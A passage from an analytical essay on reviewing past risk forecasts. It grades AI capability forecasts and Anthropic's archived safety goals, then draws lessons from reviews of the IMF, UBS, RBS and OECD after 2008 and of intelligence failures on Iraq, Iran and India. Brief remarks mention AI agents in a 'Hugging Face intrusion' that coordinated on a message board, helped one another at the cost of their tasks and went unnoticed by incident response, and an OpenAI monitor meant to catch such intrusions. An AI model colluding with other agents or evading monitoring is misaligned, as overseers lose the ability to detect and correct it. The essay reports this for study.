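| Epoch AI | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Futures Project | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
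| AI Futures Project | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' AI estimates in the 2022 tournament. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to four results that all occurred. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000. That figure greatly overstates the case against bad luck, because the results all depended on rapid progress in language models. But however closely events are linked, the chance of all of them happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which here was 2.3%.

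*AI 2027* erred mostly in the other direction. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% when it averaged individual predictions instead of categories. Progress on the length of coding tasks that models can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. A reviewer should use the published graph, since readers saw that forecast.

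By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90%, but the authors had removed some older predictions from the comparison, so the two grades do not measure quite the same thing. They also listed clear misses. For example, China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and on the survey they used, public concern about AI had grown far less than they expected.

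More recent gradings still find that most people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The annual State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own 69 forecasts. This 48% hit rate can't show whether the forecasts were well calibrated, because it would be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely but poor if they were almost certain.

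Predicting faster progress in every forecast in response to this record would reduce one kind of error by adding to the other. Tetlock and Mellers call this the crudest form of organisational learning: "Whatever you do next time, don't make the last mistake." In the 2025 survey, forecasts were too low for hacking and too high for software repairs, so raising every forecast would have improved the first and worsened the second.

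A good record of forecasting capabilities is also weak evidence of good judgment about risk. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the chance of a global catastrophe. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey but was very wrong about how the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had behaved.

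### Anthropic's archive of safety goals

Anthropic has published one record that outsiders can partly score. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, and *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old versions, some of which state how confident the company was.

| Goal | Stated confidence | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how data retention affects safety | "Highly confident" | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
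| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | "Highly confident" | April 1, 2026 | Done "by April 2nd" |
| Find ways around weapons filters as well as outside testers do | "Moderate confidence" | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | High for some parts, moderate for others | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly done |
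| Publish policy proposals | None stated | July 1, 2026 | Done by July 8 |

To score these, a reviewer has to invent numbers for the words. Suppose "highly confident" means 90% and "moderate confidence" means 65%. The Brier score for the first three goals is then 0.05 if Anthropic began the security projects on time, or 0.31 if it began them a day late and the reviewer counts that as a miss. The phrase "By April 2nd" is compatible with either start date. A one-day delay hardly matters for safety, but a forecaster needs to decide beforehand whether it counts as a miss.

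The constitution goal is harder to score. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it would keep the constitution up to date and check its training data. It had high confidence in the parts of its planned assessments of model behaviour that did not involve interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Those parts seem to include thoroughly testing its own arguments that its models are aligned, which it later reported doing less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may have been a sensible use of staff time, but the archive contains no verdict on whether the original goal was met.

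Even the clearest success leaves some doubt. The weapons-filter goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, but Anthropic made the final judgment itself.

Developers can also change a goal before they miss it. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of one security project by May 15, but ten days before the deadline it moved the date to September 30 to put the resources into other security work. It hadn't said how confident it was in either date. A reviewer can see the change only because the archive keeps a dated copy of each version, which is more than most developers offer.

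Anthropic moves a goal to the archive after completing or meaningfully changing it. An overdue goal that nobody has revised would stay on the Roadmap, so a reviewer who scored only the archive would probably overestimate Anthropic's success. All of these goals also concern work that Anthropic could speed up by assigning more people to it. None of them is a forecast of what a model will be able to do or how likely it is to cause harm.

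## What did the reviews after the 2008 financial crisis find?

AI developers have only begun to review their past risk judgments, but banks, regulators and economic forecasters had to review theirs after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had packaged American mortgages, many of them made to borrowers with poor credit, into securities that investors around the world bought. US house prices peaked in 2006, more and more borrowers defaulted, and by September 2008 the losses threatened to bring down the global financial system. Most of the institutions responsible for judging this risk had thought it was small.

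### The evaluation of the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), an organisation of governments, monitors the world economy and warns its members of dangers. Twice a year it publishes one report on economic growth and another on financial markets, and it reports regularly on each member's economy. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which operates independently of the IMF's managers, examined how well the IMF had done this work from 2004 to 2007.

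The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that made a crisis possible, and whether it had told its members about them. They did not blame it for failing to predict the crisis itself, since they considered crises inherently unpredictable. They read internal and published documents, interviewed staff, board members and national officials, and drew on several surveys. Their aim was "learning, rather than accountability", and they openly used hindsight. That was reasonable for working out what to fix, but it makes the evaluation much better evidence that the IMF's judgments were inaccurate than that they were unreasonable.

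The evaluators accepted a finding when independent sources agreed on it, and discarded accounts that nothing else supported. This protects against people with grudges but is less suited to finding suppressed doubts, because someone who objected alone may have nobody to confirm their account.

The IMF judged the risks badly before the crisis. In April 2007 it said in its growth report that risks to the world economy had declined since the previous September, and in August its managers still called the outlook "very favorable". In its financial report, the IMF had identified many of the real dangers at one time or another, but in general terms, without estimating their size, and under reassuring headlines. Many of the national officials the evaluators interviewed had time to read only the two reports' executive summaries. Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of the country's annual output in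 2003 to almost 1,000%, but in 2007 the IMF worried mainly that Iceland's economy was overheating, and described its prospects as "enviable".

For years before the crisis, the IMF warned its members prominently that investors might suddenly abandon the dollar, which would lower the currency's value and raise interest rates. When the crisis came, investors rushed to buy dollars instead, and interest rates fell to new lows. Part of the trouble was that the IMF had concentrated on the wrong danger, and the evaluators suspected that this led staff to ignore evidence of other risks. A reviewer who looked only at the missed crisis might overlook this and conclude that the IMF was too optimistic about everything.

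The IMF may also have given warnings that nobody can now assess. It sometimes delivered sensitive messages to governments privately and orally, and some of the officials who received them admitted they could not remember what the IMF had said.

### Why warnings did not spread

According to the evaluation's chapter on causes, the IMF's departments seldom shared information. In one survey, almost half of the respondents from departments that dealt with individual countries said they seldom or never used the IMF's own report on financial markets. Departments usually commented on each other's drafts only after the writers had settled their views.

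Staff also had reasons to keep quiet. Several senior people thought strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that turned out wrong. Many believed management would side with a powerful government against them. They saw little overt pressure from the United States, but some other large countries pushed hard for softer wording. The evaluators thought self-censorship was probably the only political constraint that mattered much.

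Most of this testimony dates from after the crisis, when staff had an obvious failure to explain. In October 2009, one of the departments covering the worst-hit countries surveyed its staff, and 98% thought it important to give priority to work on vulnerabilities and crisis risks. They might not have answered that way in 2006. Just under half agreed that their ideas and opinions were "considered and listened to". This result is more useful because it concerns their daily experience rather than the crisis.

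Earlier reviews are better evidence because hindsight about 2008 cannot have influenced them. In 1995, after a crisis in Mexico, an internal report found that the IMF's culture did not encourage frank discussion of risks. A review in 1999 urged managers to support staff who gave frank advice, and another in 2005 criticised the isolation of departments. But these faults were present for at least ten years, through good judgments and bad, so they can't by themselves explain why the IMF's judgment before the 2008 crisis went wrong.

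In 2001 the IMF introduced a regular exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. In September 2007 the exercise gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. A full assessment of its accuracy would also count the countries it flagged that needed no help. The IMF did not apply the exercise to rich countries, even though some senior staff and board members had suggested doing so in 2003 and 2004. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform those governments.

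The same organisation therefore did better where it routinely checked for risks and had less reason to defer. This supports the evaluators' view that deference to rich countries did real damage, though the problems in emerging economies were also more familiar and so easier to spot.

In 2009 the IMF extended the exercise to rich countries, and staff showed that the new method, applied to data available in 2006, would have rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high-risk. The evaluators noted that the method's designers already knew about the crisis when they built it. OpenAI's claim that its August 2026 monitor would have caught the July intrusion may have the same weakness.

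### Rajan's warning

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that new financial products could make the financial system more dangerous under some conditions. The common view was that these products made it safer by spreading risk among many investors. He said that fund managers had growing incentives to take risks, and that low interest rates encouraged them to push prices too high. If confidence then failed, banks might stop lending to one another, and a full liquidity crisis could follow, in which even sound institutions struggle to find cash. Rajan thought the world should prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn".

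The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument in other publications. According to the evaluators, it did not influence the IMF's work programme or its main reports. The most common explanation they heard was that staff had considered the danger unlikely. Some people thought other departments had resented that Rajan took the lead on financial matters. The evaluators concluded that nobody had clear responsibility for following up.

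The first explanation is a poor answer to Rajan, who had also called the danger improbable. He argued that a crisis would be costly enough to justify preparing for it anyway, so staff needed to estimate the cost, or at least find out who would bear the losses. That criticism doesn't depend on what happened in 2008.

Still, the speech is weaker evidence than it may seem. Rajan described how a crisis could happen but didn't predict when, and the evaluators found the speech by looking for people who had been right. Their list of early warnings includes those from economists, regulators and an investor who foresaw parts of the crisis, but leaves out equally confident warnings from those years that proved wrong. The list therefore can't show how easily an IMF economist in 2005 could have told which warnings were right.

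Some objections at the time came from inside the IMF. In the spring of 2005 one board member described the staff's favourable assessment as "the calm before the storm". In 2006 a team of the IMF's own financial experts outlined how a systemic crisis might unfold, with banks heavily exposed to American mortgages, and nobody followed it up. To show that these views received a fair hearing, the IMF would need a document from the period in which somebody weighed them and gave reasons for rejecting them.

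### Which criticisms survive the staff's reply?

IMF staff published a response in January 2011. They accepted that the IMF had failed to call attention to the growing dangers and broadly agreed with the recommendations, but disputed several of the explanations.

The response called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation", which is a fair complaint. It said that staff had arguably considered contrarian views and wrongly preferred the much larger body of mainstream evidence, but it gave no example. The evaluators had also recommended hiring a more diverse staff with more financial experts. The response pointed out that most financial experts had missed the crisis too, and that the people the evaluators praised for foreseeing it were mostly economists with doctorates from American and British universities. More diversity may be a good idea, but the evaluation provides little evidence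 that it would have helped.

Staff and the evaluators also disagreed about missing data. Staff argued that they could not see what banks held off their balance sheets, or whether the new securities were spreading risk or concentrating it. The evaluators had already argued that in April 2008 the IMF estimated financial losses of up to $1 trillion without any additional access to data. This argument is weak, because by then staff knew from the crisis where to look. A better one is that the IMF had praised the same banks and securities despite the missing data. If staff could not see whether risk was spreading or concentrating, they had no grounds for reassurance, and their response does not address this.

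In their response, staff also accused the evaluators of quoting selectively. They argued that the full reports on the United States and the United Kingdom had mentioned many of the weaknesses but misjudged their importance. That makes the reports look more careful, but a government told that a weakness mattered little had no reason to act on it. Staff also denied that they had recommended that India open its economy to foreign capital faster, a dispute the documents should settle.

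The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often towards emphasising risks. The most useful objection in the staff's response was that this could lead to false alarms and routine lists of dangers that governments would learn to ignore.

An invented example shows why they had a point. Suppose a crisis occurs in 20 out of 1,000 country-years, and the IMF warns before 16 of them but also in 20% of the 980 country-years without a crisis. About one in 13 of its 212 warnings is then right. If it warns more readily, it might catch 18 of the crises but also warn in 40% of the country-years without one, so that only about one warning in 23 is right. The change could still be worthwhile because crises are so costly, but only if governments keep listening.

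The criticisms of how the IMF handled doubts hold up best against the reply. The IMF's headlines reassured readers about risks that its own specialists had raised, nobody had to answer Rajan, and staff thought that disagreeing could hurt their careers. The reply called this last problem valid, "if exceedingly difficult".

### Did the IMF change?

By the time the evaluation came out, the IMF had begun searching regularly for unlikely but severe dangers and had made financial stability examinations mandatory for the 25 most important financial sectors. Its managing director also suggested inviting outside experts with differing views to comment on staff reports. Lamdany's *Crisis Prevention and Management* describes how the IMF used lessons from earlier crises in its response to the 2008 crisis.

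The evaluators were cautious about such reforms, noting that the IMF had recognised the need for similar steps after earlier crises but had failed to carry some of them out or got disappointing results. The same office returned to the subject in *IMF Response to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2014). Lamdany co-led both evaluations, so the office kept its knowledge of the case but did not get a fresh perspective.

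New procedures are much easier to verify than new habits. The IMF could test whether staff feel freer to disagree by repeating the 2009 survey questions every few years, including in years without a crisis. A single answer of "just under half" is hard to interpret without a later one to compare it with.

### Three other kinds of review

UBS, a Swiss bank, reviewed its own mortgage losses in 2008, and its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, checked that review in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) is the British Financial Services Authority's account of RBS, a bank it had supervised and that needed £45.5 billion of public money. Pain, Lewis and colleagues measured the errors in the OECD's economic forecasts in *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (2014).

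| | UBS | RBS | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the review | The Swiss regulator | A parliamentary committee | The OECD |
| Who carried it out | 20 of the bank's own lawyers | The bank's supervisor | OECD economists |
| What they could see | The bank's internal affairs | Supervision and investigation findings, including three reports by the accountants PwC | Dated forecasts and later growth figures |
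| Outside check | The Swiss regulator | Two experts working for the committee | None needed to confirm the size of the errors |
| What it left open | How much each cause mattered, and which managers were responsible | Whether a separate investigation would have found more | Whether forecasters had kept doubts to themselves |

UBS's lawyers wrote a 400-page report for the regulator, and the bank published a summary for shareholders, according to the business publication CFO. Both documents were frank about how the bank had deceived itself. UBS had kept about $50 billion of the supposedly safest mortgage securities and had insured many of them only against losses of up to 2–4% of their value. It then treated these positions as fully protected and left them out of its risk reports. If a bank held $1 billion of such securities, insured against the first 3% of lost value, and they fell by 20%,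 it would lose $170 million on a position it had reported as having no risk.

UBS's leaders asked about the American housing market in September 2006, and the investment bankers reassured them. Rupert Jolley, who led the inquiry, told *CFO* that the bankers gave these assurances in good faith: "The culture of the bank was to rely upon each other's word." The chairman and chief executive did not get a complete picture of the bank's exposure until August 6, 2007.

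The regulator confirmed UBS's conclusions "in all relevant aspects", but it handled hindsight badly. It found that some senior decisions had been "justified at the time" and that nobody could have foreseen the crisis's practical effects, yet it ruled, "with the benefit of hindsight", that UBS had failed to assess and limit its risks and so had broken the rules on proper conduct. Whether a bank broke such a rule should depend on what it knew or could have found out, and there was evidence about that. According to Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008), the desk that bought these securities ignored its own analysis of the market in the second quarter of 2007, bought billions more and asked for higher limits. In UBS's favour, its research analysts had not expected the top-rated securities to suffer, although they had published plenty of evidence that the mortgage market was getting worse.

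The regulator was not neutral either, since it conceded that supervisors had also failed to recognise the risks in time. In 2010, on the recommendation of a parliamentary committee, UBS published a second review with opinions from two outside academics. Lanka Business Online reported that in 2008 the bank had seen no "fundamental flaw in relation to its objectives". In 2010 it admitted that it had not properly planned its investment bank's growth and that this had contributed significantly to the losses, according to Swissinfo's *UBS reveals shortcomings during crisis*.

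The Financial Services Authority was criticised for first publishing only a brief statement about its RBS investigation. Parliament's Treasury Committee then forced it to produce a full report and had two experts, Bill Knight and David Walker, review it before publication, according to MPA's *Treasury Committee forces FSA report into RBS failure*. They assessed whether the report was fair and balanced about both the bank's failure and the authority's own supervision, and whether it reflected the investigators' findings. The committee's chairman later said their review had greatly improved the report's content and objectivity.

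The authority mainly blamed poor decisions by the bank's managers and board, but also admitted that its own supervision had not challenged them enough. It considered enforcement proceedings separately and decided against them. Separating these questions gives some protection against hindsight, because reviewers can call a decision poor without calling it misconduct. But a supervisor has an interest in where the blame falls. In October 2012 the committee published its own conclusion under the title *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO*. The takeover of ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, had helped to ruin RBS.

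The OECD's economists had the easiest judgments to review, because their old forecasts were dated numbers. CFO reported that the forecasts published each May for the following year's growth were 1.4 percentage points too high on average between 2007 and 2012. A persistent error in one direction is hard to attribute to bad luck, although the years were not independent because one long crisis affected them all.

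The economists' explanations are less certain than their measurements. For example, they found that the recovery fell further short of forecasts in countries whose banks had entered the crisis with little capital, but they discovered this pattern after the event, so it needs testing on another crisis. According to the OECD's summary, they also attributed much of the later error to the forecasters' repeated assumption that the euro area's debt crisis would stabilise or ease. Forecasters need some such assumption, but by repeating this one they left the main danger out of the forecast. The OECD has since started to use measures of financial conditions, which it had previously neglected.

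Pain and colleagues point out that many other forecasters made the same mistakes. This suggests that the OECD was not unusually careless, but the forecasters may all have been copying one another or relying on the same weak models.

### How far does the comparison with AI developers go?

UBS is the closest match to an AI developer because it was judging risks it had created and was profiting from. It also habitually reported risk only after subtracting its protections. UBS assumed in its reports that its insurance was adequate, and Anthropic assumed in its February 2026 weapons rating that its filters and manual vetting were working. In both cases, readers of the final figure could not see how much danger would remain if the protection failed.

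The IMF was judging other people's risks, so it resembles an outside evaluator such as METR more than an AI developer. It depended on governments for access, and the United States repeatedly refused a full examination of its financial system between 2004 and 2007. Staff also hesitated to contradict central banks that had better data and many excellent economists. An evaluator that depends on a developer's data and consent could easily become hesitant to contradict the developer.

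The IMF's experience with scattered warnings applies more directly to developers. At OpenAI, two groups of staff had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders of incident response apparently did not hear about it in time.

The comparison is weaker for outside authority. The IMF has a public duty to warn its members, the Swiss regulator could order UBS to answer a detailed questionnaire, and Parliament could keep pressing until it got a proper report on RBS. OpenAI, by contrast, itself chose which dates its outside investigators would examine.

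Developers also have far less data than the OECD, which could compare its errors with those it made during the 1970s oil shock and found them similar in size. Anthropic's risk reports go back only to February 2026 and mostly rate dangers that have never occurred. For now, developers can apply the OECD's method only to their forecasts of capabilities.

The financial reviews were also slow compared with the pace of AI risk reporting. The evaluation of the IMF appeared more than three years after the crisis began, and the investigation of RBS took 17 months, according to Financial Regulation International's *Royal Bank of Scotland*. On its reporting schedule, Anthropic would replace a risk report at least twice during a 17-month review of it. The findings would still be useful if the same people had written the newer reports in the same way.

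## What did the reviews of intelligence failures find?

The IMF and the banks underestimated dangers, whereas American and British intelligence agencies overestimated the danger from Iraq. In October 2002 the American agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint judgment, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no biological stocks, no substantial chemical stocks and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

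### Three reviews and what they left out

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) was the first major review to appear. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) came out five days later. It is known as the Butler Review after its chairman, Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) followed in March.

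| | Senate committee | Butler Review | WMD Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The committee itself, June 2003 | Prime Minister Tony Blair, February 2004 | President George W. Bush, February 2004 |
| Task | Decide whether the agencies' judgments were reasonable, objective and properly passed on | Assess the accuracy of British intelligence and explain why it differed from post-war findings | Explain why American judgments differed so much from post-war findings |
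| Access | About 45,000 pages and over 200 interviews, but not the President's daily briefs | Intelligence reports, government papers and private testimony | All the documents the agencies had used, some daily briefs and hundreds of interviews |
| Left out | Officials' public use of the intelligence, postponed to a second phase | The reasons for going to war | How policymakers used the intelligence |

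The Senate committee reviewed the agencies' reasoning separately from their accuracy, much as a review of past risk judgments should. In 2004 it assessed whether the agencies' conclusions followed from their evidence. It left the comparison with post-war discoveries to a later report, *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). The committee accepted that an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be right. Its staff also tried to disregard the post-war discoveries until they had analysed the older material. This was sensible, but Fischhoff's experiments suggest that trying to ignore an outcome achieves little.

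The White House refused to show the committee the President's daily briefs, so the committee could not fully determine whether the agencies had passed on their judgments properly. The WMD Commission saw some of these briefs and found that they had the same faults as the estimate, but worse. Some headlines were more alarming than the text beneath them, and a steady stream of items from one source could look like mounting evidence.

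### Weak sources and strong assumptions

The agencies had very little information. After 1998 the CIA had no sources of its own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons. Almost everything it believed about mobile biological laboratories came from an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Department officers who passed on Curveball's reports saw themselves as "conduits" and left analysts to judge whether he was truthful. Some CIA officers doubted him, but their doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. In Britain, Butler's committee reported that post-war checks had raised doubts about a high proportion of the human sources.

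With so little information, analysts relied on Iraq's past behaviour. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but found that analysts had gone from suspecting this to wanting proof that Iraq did *not* have them. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

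Such reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* a possible piece of evidence, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

An analyst's confidence today is therefore an average of what it would be after seeing the evidence and after not seeing it. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has weapons, would be 90% sure if a search found suspicious equipment, and thinks there is an even chance that it will. If the search finds nothing, the analyst must drop to 70%. An analyst who stays at 80% because "they must have hidden it" was wrong to treat finding equipment as evidence.

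The Senate committee also found that analysts had based conclusions on earlier conclusions without carrying forward the uncertainties, which it called "layering". Analysts thought a particular kind of tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred from this that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and then inferred from the movements that it had resumed production and might hold 500 tonnes. If each of these three steps had a 70% chance of being right, given the one before, there was a 34% chance that all three were right.

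Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, but analysts did not know this and mistook some of the increase in images for an increase in activity. An AI developer that expands its monitoring could similarly mistake a rise in alerts for a rise in the behavior it monitors.

Editing also removed expressions of uncertainty. The classified estimate introduced its claim about biological weapons with "We judge that", while the public version stated the claim as a fact. The official in charge told Senate staff that he had asked the drafter of the public version to avoid "we" for purely stylistic reasons, because he did not know who would be named as its author.

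### Did politicians shape the judgments?

The early reviews left much of this question unanswered. The Senate committee postponed examining whether policymakers misused the intelligence, and its vice chairman, John Rockefeller, spoke of "real frustration" at the delay, according to the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004). The committee did not publish its report on officials' public statements until 2008. In Britain, Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly had already declined to consider whether the intelligence was strong enough to justify war. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Butler noted critics' complaints that his terms of reference also excluded the reasons for war.

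Both American reviews considered whether officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons, and found no evidence of this. The analysts who worked on those weapons all told the WMD Commission that political pressure had not altered their conclusions. But people seldom admit to bending a judgment, and may not notice themselves doing it. One senior defence analyst told Senate staff that it was generally understood which assessments Pentagon officials would welcome, but could not give an example of this affecting work on Iraq.

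Rockefeller and two other Democratic senators, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, added their own views to the Senate committee's report, arguing that analysts had worked under intense pressure. The CIA's ombudsman, who hears complaints about political bias, had told the committee that the "hammering" over Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

The three senators quoted an email that a CIA official sent the day before Powell's speech, replying to a colleague who had raised concerns about a source on mobile biological laboratories. The official wrote that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what the source had said, but that they owed somebody a warning if the colleague honestly had reservations. The email predates the war, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. It suggests that staff could come to think their doubts would make no difference, without anyone ordering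 them to change a conclusion.

There are two good reasons to doubt that pressure was the main cause of the errors about weapons. The nuclear judgment began to shift in early 2001, before the attacks of September 11. Officials also pushed hard for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but the analysts largely held firm. However, analysts may have found it harder to resist pressure to sound more certain about something they already believed than pressure to assert a link they doubted. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

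Britain's Chilcot Inquiry, which reported in 2016, could examine both the intelligence and the government's decisions. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. But Blair wrote in the foreword that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The inquiry concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approved Britain's intelligence assessments, should have told him that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

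Chilcot also found that neither this committee nor the policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. The inquiry rejected Blair's argument that nobody could have known how difficult the occupation would be. It said that foreseeing the difficulties did not require hindsight, because officials had explicitly identified several of the main risks before the invasion.

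### Jervis's critique

Robert Jervis thought the reviewers had reasoned badly. They knew the estimates were wrong, and he thought they concluded too easily that the reasoning must have been poor and that better reasoning would have found the truth. They criticised analysts for reading ambiguous evidence in the light of their expectations, but did not check whether analysts had done the same when their estimates were right. Everyone interprets new evidence partly through existing beliefs, and this is often sensible.

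Jervis argued that better analysis in 2002 would have lowered the agencies' confidence, but might not have reversed their conclusion. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden much of its nuclear work before 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years. It was hard to believe that Iraq had got rid of its weapons but would not prove it.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an analyst discards Curveball and the other bad sources, and from Iraq's history alone puts the chance of hidden chemical or biological weapons at 80%. United Nations inspectors return in November 2002 and find nothing. The analyst thinks the inspectors had a 60% chance of missing hidden weapons, and would certainly have found nothing if there were none. The odds that Iraq has weapons fall from 4:1 to 2.4:1, a probability of about 71%. The analyst still wrongly believes that Iraq probably has weapons, but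 is much less certain than the estimate, which stated it as fact.

The WMD Commission was closer to Jervis's position than his criticism suggests. It wrote that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. It added that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong but "far more defensible". The Commission also partly answered the complaint about missing comparisons by examining Libya, whose nuclear and chemical programmes the agencies had judged correctly. But it credited that success mainly to innovative ways of collecting information, so the comparison does not show whether the analysts reasoned differently about Libya than about Iraq.

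Jervis's argument is much stronger for the general suspicion that Iraq had kept some weapons than for the judgment that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the nuclear judgment without the evidence of the aluminium tubes. The Energy Department, which had the most expertise, thought the tubes were not for centrifuges but that Iraq's other activities were enough to support the same judgment. An analyst who agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes, and with the CIA that the other evidence was not enough, would have had no basis for the judgment. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from it at the time. Better analysis could therefore have reversed the nuclear judgment using only what the agencies knew in 2002.

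Jervis also pointed out that other countries' intelligence services had believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, even where the government opposed the war. American political pressure cannot easily explain that. But the services had shared reports without always identifying the sources, so several could have relied on the same informant and seemed to confirm one another.

Another objection is that Jervis concentrated on the wrong failure. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that intelligence errors cannot be blamed for the decision to invade, because the public campaign for war began before the estimate existed. The Senate's record supports part of this argument, since members of the committee, not the White House, requested the estimate in September 2002. But the estimate could still have influenced Congress,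 which was about to vote on the war.

### The Shah and the Indian bomb

Jervis had reviewed an earlier failure for the CIA. In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) examined why the agency's analysts had not recognised the danger to the Shah of Iran before the revolution. The study covers mid-1977 to November 7, 1978, about ten weeks before the Shah fled.

Analysts believed that the Shah was strong and would crack down if the protests became truly dangerous. Because he had not done so, they concluded that the protests were not truly dangerous. The belief was plausible, but only the Shah's failure to act when his rule was plainly collapsing could have disproved it, and by then a warning would have been useless. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of Jervis's later book, calls the analysts' test "a worthless metric".

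Analysts also underestimated religion as a political force. The study opens with an 1892 dispatch from a British ambassador about mullahs leading a large protest movement in Iran. The dispatch shows that the clergy's political power was not a new idea, though Devlin and Jervis chose the quotation after the clergy had won.

Later work has broadly supported the study's account of a slow response. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes a "persistently rosy view" in Washington that the Shah could manage on his own. In *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) used computers to analyse diplomatic cables and found that American officials in Iran had reported the protests but at first did not stress how severe the situation was. Jervis co-wrote that paper, so it is not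 a fully independent check.

In May 1998, American agencies failed to foresee India's nuclear tests. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked Admiral David Jeremiah to find out why, and Jeremiah reported within about three weeks. India's new governing party had promised before the election to consider adding nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal, but Jeremiah concluded that American officials and analysts had assumed the party would behave as they themselves would. India had also learned from the Americans detecting its test preparations in 1995 and 1996, and this time it hid the signs it knew they looked for.

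In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), Tenet said, "We did not get it right. Period." The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* found that policymakers shared the blame with analysts. The agencies had also failed to predict India's first test, in 1974, and the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* calls the official explanations of the two failures "strikingly similar". In 2004 the Senate committee said that several earlier reviews, including Jeremiah's, had already identified weaknesses it found again in the work on Iraq.

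Analysts similarly assumed that if Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had nothing to hide, he would prove it. One source told the Americans before the war that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons, because in the Middle East that would amount to suicide. Intelligence officers treated such reports as disinformation because of the prevailing view.

People who judge AI models can also wrongly assume that the models share their motives. Ajeya Cotra, for example, was surprised that agents in the Hugging Face intrusion would risk failing their own tasks to help the group. A reviewer can check for this by asking what motives the people making a judgment attributed to the model, and what evidence they had. The reviewer can also ask what observation would have changed their minds, and whether they could have made that observation in time to be useful.

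### Learning the wrong lesson from 1991

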